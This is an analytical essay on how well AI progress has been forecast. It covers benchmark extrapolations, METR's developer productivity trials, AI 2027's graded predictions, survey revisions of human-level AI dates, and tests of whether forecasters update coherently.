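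The best FrontierMath score reached 94% by September 2026, and extrapolating from earlier scores in odds came much closer to that than extrapolating in percentage points. If the launch score is taken as 2%, the best score rose 38 points, to 40%, in the 14 months to the end of 2025. At the same number of points per month, it would have reached about 64% by September 2026. In odds, the score rose from 1:49 to 2:3, a factor of 33. At that rate, nine more months would multiply the odds by another 9.4, giving about 86%.

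That comparison makes the log-odds scale look better than it should, because the result depends on where the trend starts. Starting from the 25% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, the odds only doubled in a year. Extending that trend gives 53% for September 2026, and a straight line gives 51%. (Epoch AI later measured only about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, so the true starting point is in doubt.) The choice of scale matters most when scores are in single figures, and much less once they are near 50%. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026 the odds rose by a factor of about 23, so progress sped up on either reading, and no extension of the earlier trend would have reached 94%.

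## Cases where experts expected too much

The founders of AI research expected machines to match people within a few decades. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

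These statements are famous because they failed, so they can't show how common such mistakes were. To find that out, someone has to collect predictions without regard to how they turned out.

### 95 dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had found in literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the median expert's date if the source reported several experts' opinions. If the predictor gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

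The predicted dates for AI's arrival were often fifty years apart, so at least one date in each such pair is wrong by 25 years or more. Predictors most often chose a date 16 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 34% fell in that range, as did 39% of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those had clustered at about the same distance. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

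Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at their predicted date, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

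| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts seem to differ. People working on general AI expected it soonest, which could reflect what they knew or why they had chosen the work.

The 15 failures are weaker evidence of optimism than they seem, because until human-level AI exists, a predicted date can be proved wrong only if it was too early. Someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2150 may turn out to be wrong by a century, but in 2012 that prediction could not yet be counted as a failure. The collection therefore shows that many experts were inaccurate, but not whether most of them predicted dates too early or too late.

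In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five famous cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field's ambitions. They found that experts were generally overconfident. Overconfidence is different from optimism, since a critic who is certain that machines will never do something can also be overconfident.

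### Developers who were slower with AI

An experiment can show that forecasts were too high or too low, because its result arrives on a known date either way. METR ran one between February and June 2025 to measure how much AI tools sped up experienced programmers. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

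The developers listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When it was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

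| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and all three forecasts were far outside it. Tasks took nearly twice as long as the machine-learning experts had forecast (1.19 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.9). The experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 or $100 for accuracy, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

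The experts had some reason to expect a large speed-up. Two earlier experiments had measured speed-ups of 56% and 21%, and the experts' forecasts were about halfway between these. But those experiments used small, self-contained exercises, while METR's developers worked on projects they knew extremely well, which averaged over a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size.

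The developers' own error is harder to explain. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Yet even after months of using the tools, they thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so a survey of these developers would have wrongly found a speedup.

### Why the slowdown is out of date

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low an estimate of the speedup. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they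 had held back tasks they would hate to do without AI, which are probably the ones where it helps most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

Other evidence suggests that the gains have grown since the first trial, although none of it repeats that trial's comparison. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such answers. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

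Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, avoided self-reports by starting from a figure published by Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Research involves more than code, so Kwa used a standard economic formula in which the gain in total output is

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which the amount of code increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of about 2.8. Kwa lowers the estimate to about 2.5 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the figure falls to around 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis, but even a factor of 2 would be a large speedup rather than a slowdown.

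A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using Anthropic's Fable 5 with people using its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't measure the total speed-up from AI, but it shows how quickly a measurement made with one model can go out of date.

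METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

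The forecast of 38% less time meant working about 1.6 times as fast. It was badly wrong for experienced developers in early 2025, but if Kwa is roughly right, it would have been too low for Anthropic's researchers a year later.

### Tasks whose dates moved later

The AI Impacts surveys seem to provide more evidence that researchers expected too much. Grace and colleagues compared the dates researchers gave in 2016 for 18 tasks with those from the later surveys. Fifteen had moved later, which looks as if researchers were correcting their earlier optimism.

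Part of the change comes from AI Impacts' fitted curves, which give a date after the survey even for tasks that AI can already do. Suppose the 2016 respondents gave a task a 50% chance of being done by 2021, and a lab did it in 2020. The 2022 survey would still produce a date after 2022, so the forecast would appear to move later even though AI had done the task sooner than predicted. By Levermore's reading, the 2016 respondents gave eight of their 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being done by early 2022, so the dates for those eight had to move later whether or not AI could do them by then.

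That probably can't account for all 15. But a later date shows only that a later group of researchers expected slower progress, and they may have been the ones who were wrong. Levermore compared the 2016 forecasts with results and found no general over-optimism to correct. In the next revision, between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11.

The forecasts for occupations are more informative, because the dates given in 2016 were still in the future when AI Impacts asked again. Those dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons, and all three moved later in 2022 and 2023. The date for AI researchers' own occupation moved earlier. Unlike AI research, driving and surgery depend on physical skill, so researchers seem to have become more doubtful about robots and more hopeful about software.

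### Promises from company leaders

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). He added that in 12 months AI might be writing essentially all of it. The first prediction can be graded once someone decides whose code counts and how to measure it. The second is much harder to prove wrong because he said "might".

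The first deadline passed in September 2025. When The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to assess the prediction, Claude gave it an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim more carefully and read it as generously as possible, applying it only to Anthropic. About seven months after Amodei made the prediction, the author still thought it was false.

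Opinions had shifted by the second deadline. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, returned to the prediction, which the blogger had saved for a year expecting to laugh at it. The post concluded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines, but gave no count. The previous month, METR had put the Anthropic tool Claude Code's share of changes on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, at about 4%. The true share for AI was surely much higher, because people also use other tools and a lot of AI-written code carries no label, but nobody has shown that it was 90%.

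The claim did come true within Anthropic. Kwa wrote in July 2026 that AI was already writing almost all the code there. This took between 7 and 16 months from the prediction, instead of 3 to 6. Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and his rule of thumb is that what they expect in 6 months tends to take 6 to 18. This case fits that rule, but one statement is little support for it, since leaders with products to sell make many statements.

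Even a correct forecast about lines of code would be a poor guide to how much work gets done. Kwa estimates that producing eight times as much code made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers using AI wrote far more code, but the amount of software they released did not increase as much.

### The AI 2027 scenario

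The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it contains dozens of dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared each quantity's actual rate of change with its rate in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to 75%, which shortens the wait to 16 months.

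Accuracy varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-fixing benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress in METR's time horizon was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the authors' published graph didn't match their model.

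The overall figure also depends on how they combine the results. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, but the median individual prediction was 84%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) arrived at 70% to 90% in August, after dropping some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. Some of the improvement since February may therefore come from a change in which predictions they graded.

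It would be unfair to treat the shortfall as an ordinary failed forecast. Todd notes that the scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median expectation. Lifland's median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s, well after the scenario's date. Progress at 75% of the scenario's extremely fast pace is also still faster than most experts expected.

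### Which kinds of forecast were too high

The record only partly supports the idea that forecasters underestimate what AI models can do but overestimate progress on physical tasks, effects on work and what will happen within months. This idea would reconcile these cases with the earlier ones.

| Kind of forecast | Too high | Too low, or about right |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of AI models | SWE-bench Verified, StarCraft, Angry Birds | MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath, time horizons |
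| Physical tasks | Folding laundry | None scored here |
| Effects on work | Speed of experienced developers in early 2025 | Use of AI at work, AI companies' revenue, jobs and GDP |
| Claims about the next year or so | 90% of code, overall pace of *AI 2027* | Revenue in *AI 2027*, experts' time-horizon forecasts for 2026 |

The evidence on abilities is the strongest because it includes many forecasts by different groups over several years, although the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence on physical tasks is thin. It consists mainly of one household chore and some occupations whose forecast dates moved later, which is a change in forecasts and not an observed outcome.

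Forecasts of AI's effects on work don't fit the pattern well. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The clear overestimates are of how much faster AI makes individual workers, which is harder to observe than how many people use AI or what they pay for it.

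A short deadline doesn't make a forecast too high either. LEAP's experts underestimated time horizons only eight months ahead. Amodei and *AI 2027* overestimated progress, but they were already predicting much faster progress than typical experts. Shifting every forecast towards faster progress would have improved the experts' numbers for FrontierMath but made their numbers for METR's developer trial even worse.

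## What repeated errors and revisions in one direction show

Most misses on language-model tests were in the same direction, and many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. A lasting bias would produce both patterns, but so would a single surprise that affected many forecasts at once.

### Four misses with a common cause

AI did better than the XPT's participants expected on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The obvious way to measure how wrong they were is to multiply the probabilities that each group had given to the four results:

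Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts made the combination a 3-in-100,000 event and the experts' made it a 1-in-500 event.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes these figures only as probabilities of the "achieved outcomes", which could mean the exact result or that result and anything better. Nobody would give 43.5% to one exact test score, so the benchmark figures must cover a range, most likely everything from the result upwards. If they cover a narrower band, the forecasters gave a result at least that good a higher probability than these figures, and the misses were less surprising than they look.

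Even an excellent forecaster gets a small product. If all four results had landed exactly on her median, she would have given each a 50% chance of being at least that high, and the product would be only 6%. A fairer question is how often a calibrated forecaster would get a product as low as the one observed. Her results should land in the top tenth of her range one time in ten, in the top half one time in two, and so on. For four independent questions, the chance of a product of x or lower is then

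x × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln x

Fisher's method, a standard way to combine tests, gives 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts.

At the other extreme, the four results might have moved together perfectly. The chance of all four could then be as high as the chance of the least likely one, but no higher, since all four can't be more likely than any one of them. A calibrated forecaster would also perform this poorly more often, because the four questions would effectively be one.

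| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of all four results, if independent | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Chance of all four results, if fully dependent | up to 2.3% | up to 8.6% |
| Chance that a calibrated forecaster would do this badly, if independent | 0.8% | 13% |
| Chance that a calibrated forecaster would do this badly, if fully dependent | 7% | 21% |

The four results were probably closer to fully dependent than to independent, because all four tests measured language models. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster saw a 15% chance that language models would start to improve much faster, and gave each result a 60% chance if that happened and 1% if it didn't. Each result then had about a 10% chance overall, close to the superforecasters' actual average of 9.7%. Multiplying the four probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 10,000, but her probability for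 all four was 0.15 × 0.6⁴, or about 2%. Her four low forecasts would all follow from one possible mistake, which was giving faster improvement only a 15% chance.

The four results are fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little from language models, and weak evidence that the experts did. Later errors can also share a cause, as Todd's did when he doubted that the faster trend would last.

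Another reason the experts came closer on AI may be that experts are generally optimistic about their own fields. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on the tournament's climate technology questions, but there it made them less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median was nearly twice the superforecasters', and both were more than 30 times too high.

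### Early arrivals resolve first

According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, some XPT questions asked for a date, such as when AI would first win Olympiad gold or when an AI-written book would become a *New York Times* bestseller. Such a question resolves when the event happens, so questions about events that happen early are scored first.

This can make a perfect forecaster look badly biased. Suppose she thinks each of 20 milestones is equally likely to be reached at any time in the next 20 years, so her median for each is ten years away. She is right, and after five years AI has reached five of them. Anyone who scores only those five will find that they all came before her median, by seven and a half years on average. The milestones that take 15 or 19 years would balance them, but nobody can score those yet.

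Questions with a fixed date avoid the problem, because they resolve whether or not the event happens. The XPT's questions about 2024 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY had fixed dates, but its Olympiad question did not, and it produced the lowest probability of the four. Excluding that question, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters 4% of the time and as badly as the experts 28% of the time, even if the three scores were independent. Christiano and Yudkowsky set a 2025 deadline for their disagreement about the Olympiad, so their forecasts would have counted either way.

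Giving a forecast a fixed date helps only if people wait until then to judge it. The best score on a benchmark never falls, so a forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030. People began to describe the FrontierMath forecasts for 2030 and the time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 as misses before those dates arrived. Those forecasts were too low, or nearly so, but any forecasts from the same surveys that were too high will take longer to identify.

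Another fair way to score date questions is to look at the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by today, for every question in the set. Levermore scored the 2016 survey this way and found no large bias. The AI Digest forecasts all had the same deadline, the end of 2025, and their errors went in both directions. Among forecasts that early resolution can't have distorted, the clearest underestimates are the forecasts about language models that Hypermind's forecasters and the XPT's participants made in 2021 and 2022.

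The opposite selection effect applies to predictions of human-level AI, such as those Armstrong and Sotala collected, because only predictions that were too early can have been proven wrong so far.

### How a coherent forecaster revises

Forecasters reveal something about their accuracy even before a question resolves, because coherence limits how they can change their minds. Suppose that a forecaster gives event A a probability p today, and that tomorrow she will see one of several possible pieces of news, s₁, s₂ and so on. The rules of probability require that

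p = P(s₁) × P(A | s₁) + P(s₂) × P(A | s₂) + …

P(A | s₁) is the probability of A given the first piece of news, so it is the probability she will assign to A tomorrow if she sees that news. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This means the probability she expects to hold tomorrow equals the one she holds today. If she is at 30% now but expects to be at 40% next month, she should already be at 40%.

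The rule allows a run of revisions in one direction, since the news may happen to point the same way several times, but it limits how often large rises can occur. If a forecast of p has a chance c of ever rising to a higher probability q, then p must be at least c × q, so c is at most p/q. A forecast of 10% should reach 80% no more than one time in eight.

A forecaster who is sincerely surprised by faster progress every quarter, and revises correctly each time, is coherent, but her expectations can still be wrong. The repeated surprises count against her calibration, because she keeps giving too little probability to the kind of news that arrives. An outsider who sees only the revisions can't tell whether she is poorly calibrated or failed to take in old news.

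The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test that needs no knowledge of the news. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a single revision from p to p′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

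(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The expected value of p′ is p, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. On average, a coherent forecaster's movement therefore equals the reduction in her uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes very certain with hardly any movement is probably underreacting.

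In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and forecasts the probability that both land heads. She starts at 25%, then moves to 50% if the first toss is heads or to 0% if it is tails.

| Tosses | Her probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, then either | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

Half of all sequences start with a tail, so the average movement is 3/16, exactly her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

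Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement in the forecasts was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty, and people who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise too much after minor model releases and too little after a real breakthrough, and will then need a few more revisions to catch up.

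The test's inventors acknowledge that it is poor at catching steady drift. If a forecaster climbs from 10% to 90% in sixteen equal steps, her total movement is only 16 × 0.05² = 0.04. Her uncertainty is the same at both ends, so the excess is also 0.04, even though her eleventh step was predictable from the first ten. Averaging her signed revisions over many unrelated questions would work better, because a coherent and calibrated forecaster's rises and falls should roughly cancel.

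### Dates should slip later when nothing happens

Most AI forecasters publish a median date instead of a probability, and a coherent forecaster should not expect her median date to stay put. Suppose she thinks that an event has the same chance h of happening every year. The median is the number of years n after which the chance that it still hasn't happened falls to one half:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 1/2, so n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − h)

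With h at 2.8%, n is about 24 years, the same as the wait for HLMI in the 2023 survey. Because n doesn't depend on the current year, if a year passes without the event and she learns nothing else, her median is still 24 years away, and the date she forecasts is a year later.

A forecaster's predicted date should slip less after a year without the event if she thought the event was very unlikely in the early years. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2029, or roughly 1% in the first year. After a year without HLMI, that forecast should have slipped by a few months. Some slip is normal for every forecast of this kind because passing years rule out the earliest dates. A date that stays the same therefore reflects some news in favour of faster progress, and one that keeps moving earlier reflects more.

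The forecast date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. If respondents had assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI, six years without it would have moved the date to 2067. Compared with that date, their 2022 forecast was seven years earlier.

### The HLMI date from 2022 to 2023

Between the next two surveys, in 2022 and 2023, the date moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents in the fixed-probabilities group and found that one this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times. The change was also large compared with the effect of the answer format. The fixed-years group gave the later forecast of the two groups in 2023, but it still put a 50% chance 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

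Different people answered the two surveys, and the second drew on six publication venues instead of two. The added venues probably explain little of the shift, since respondents from them held similar opinions to those from the original two. A change in who chose to reply from the same venues is harder to rule out. ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about AI's dangers came out between the surveys, and they may have made some researchers more eager to take part.

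The same events are also the best evidence that the revisions were a response to real news. Researchers who had never seen a model like ChatGPT learned something from it, and a coherent forecaster should revise when she learns something. Forecasts for individual tasks also changed. The dates for 32 tasks became 1.0 year earlier on average, and since more than a year had also passed, the waits shrank by about two years. Most of these tasks were expected to be less than ten years away in 2023, so that is roughly a fifth of the wait. The wait for HLMI shrank by about a third. The long-range forecast therefore changed proportionally more than the short-range ones, but not by a large margin.

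The thirteen-year shift also sounds like a bigger change of mind than it was. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, and a straight line between these gives 33% by 2047. A year later, the forecast for 2047 was 50%. That rise of 17 points is substantial, but its square, 0.03, is only about an eighth of the total squared movement that a coherent forecaster at 33% should expect before the question resolves. Such a forecaster should expect some years with shifts this large, and 2023 was plausibly one of them. The shift by itself is poor evidence that the 2022 respondents had ignored something they knew. Further large shifts in the same direction would be better evidence, particularly in years with less dramatic news.

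### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP avoids the problem of changing respondents by surveying a fixed panel. In the summer of 2025, panelists gave probabilities for the level AI will reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026.

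| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, along with members of the public, so new respondents can't explain the change. The experts' revision is small because one level on the scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture. The superforecasters revised their answers twice as much, and the gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. This is consistent with superforecasters having had more to correct, given how much those in the XPT had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

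Individual answers also moved up and down more than the averages show. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. If these percentages describe the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people made large upward revisions and 29 made large downward ones. If each of them had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen more than one time in five. Most of the large changes cancelled out, so either panelists drew opposite conclusions from the same nine months or many of them answer such an abstract question a little differently each time.

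The 264 people also don't provide 264 independent tests of whether forecasters revise predictably, because they all lived through the same nine months of AI news. If that news was unexpectedly strong, most coherent forecasters would have raised their answers together, so one repeat of the question is close to one observation. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a series of expected values can't fail their test unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was each time, because a swing of any size is reasonable for someone uncertain enough. LEAP's panelists provide this information by giving a probability for each level. If LEAP keeps asking the question, it could check whether the revisions continue upward and whether the panelists who revise most are also becoming more certain.

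### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published more revisions than almost anyone and explained each one. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians went later and then earlier:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
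| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The first two medians come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project defines the Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company could do without its human researchers too. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would normally come after the Automated Coder. So when Kokotajlo put the Automated Coder in late 2029, he had moved his forecasts later by more than the roughly year and a half between the dates.

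Timelines lengthened partly because progress was slower than the fastest forecasts had assumed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August 2025. That month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up, but without any very large jumps.

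Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for returning to a forecast of mid-2028. METR had released a new version of its test and results for new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, the lower requirement accounts for about six months of the total shift of roughly a year and a half. That requirement is a judgment, so it could easily change again.

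The August revision partly reflects a change in the question. Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Their earlier materials had implied otherwise, though some of the group had already been making this assumption. A forecaster who stops allowing for delays will give an earlier date even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

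The large revision in November followed METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The forecasters all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

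Eli Lifland's change of mind was the most striking. In August, Lifland and colleagues put his median for the Automated Coder, the easier milestone, at January 2030, with a 10% chance by June 2027. A straight line between these points gives about 18% by the end of 2027, and his probability for the harder milestone by that date should have been no higher. In November it was above 50%. By the p/q rule, a coherent forecaster at 18% has at most a 36% chance of ever reaching 50%. Reaching 50% within three months should be much rarer, but a single such jump after a surprising report is not evidence of incoherence.

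Revising a forecast later and then earlier is better than always moving it the same way, and the project gave its April update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But reversals can also count against a forecaster under the movement test. Suppose she goes from 50% to 20% and then to 60%. Her movement is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which is all she should have expected before the question resolved, yet she is almost as uncertain as when she started. This is still far too little movement to show that her forecasts are incoherent. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% will exceed a total of 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.3. They recommend using the averaged version of the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, and half a dozen revisions by one person, about several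 different milestones, can't come close to that.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that many people's November revisions were overdue. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes them as people "fixing their failure to update previously" and asks what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company was already telling the public. He is right to ask, because under the rule on expected revisions, anyone who thought METR would probably confirm the company's account should have revised their forecast before the report came out. The criticism is less fair to the AI Futures Project, whose model had given the result a chance of under 4%. The project's error was being badly surprised rather than putting off a revision it saw coming. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher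 in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other forecasters still disagreed widely after the same news. Later in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, so their odds differed by a factor of at least four. By 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

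## Repairing probabilities that contradict each other

Two probabilities that contradict each other are faulty whatever happens, because some other pair is certain to be more accurate. If occupations are made of tasks, machines that can do every task (HLMI) can also do every occupation (FAOL), so HLMI can't be more likely than FAOL by the same date. A source that gave HLMI a 45% chance by some date and FAOL a 15% chance would therefore contradict itself. The AI Impacts surveys contain a contradiction of about this size.

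### Bets that lose in every case

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet. Someone who thinks an event is 45% likely should be willing to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that de Finetti called a person's probabilities incoherent if bets at those prices could add up to a sure loss. In the simplest case, a person who gives 51% to an event and 51% to its not happening buys both tickets for $1.02 and collects exactly $1 either way.

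Someone who held both the HLMI and FAOL probabilities would buy an HLMI ticket for 45 cents and sell an FAOL ticket for 15 cents, at an initial net cost of 30 cents.

| By the date | She collects | She pays out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | $0 | $0 | −$0.30 |
| Only FAOL happens | $0 | $1 | −$1.30 |
| Both happen | $1 | $1 | −$0.30 |

She would come out 70 cents ahead if HLMI arrived without FAOL, but that can't happen.

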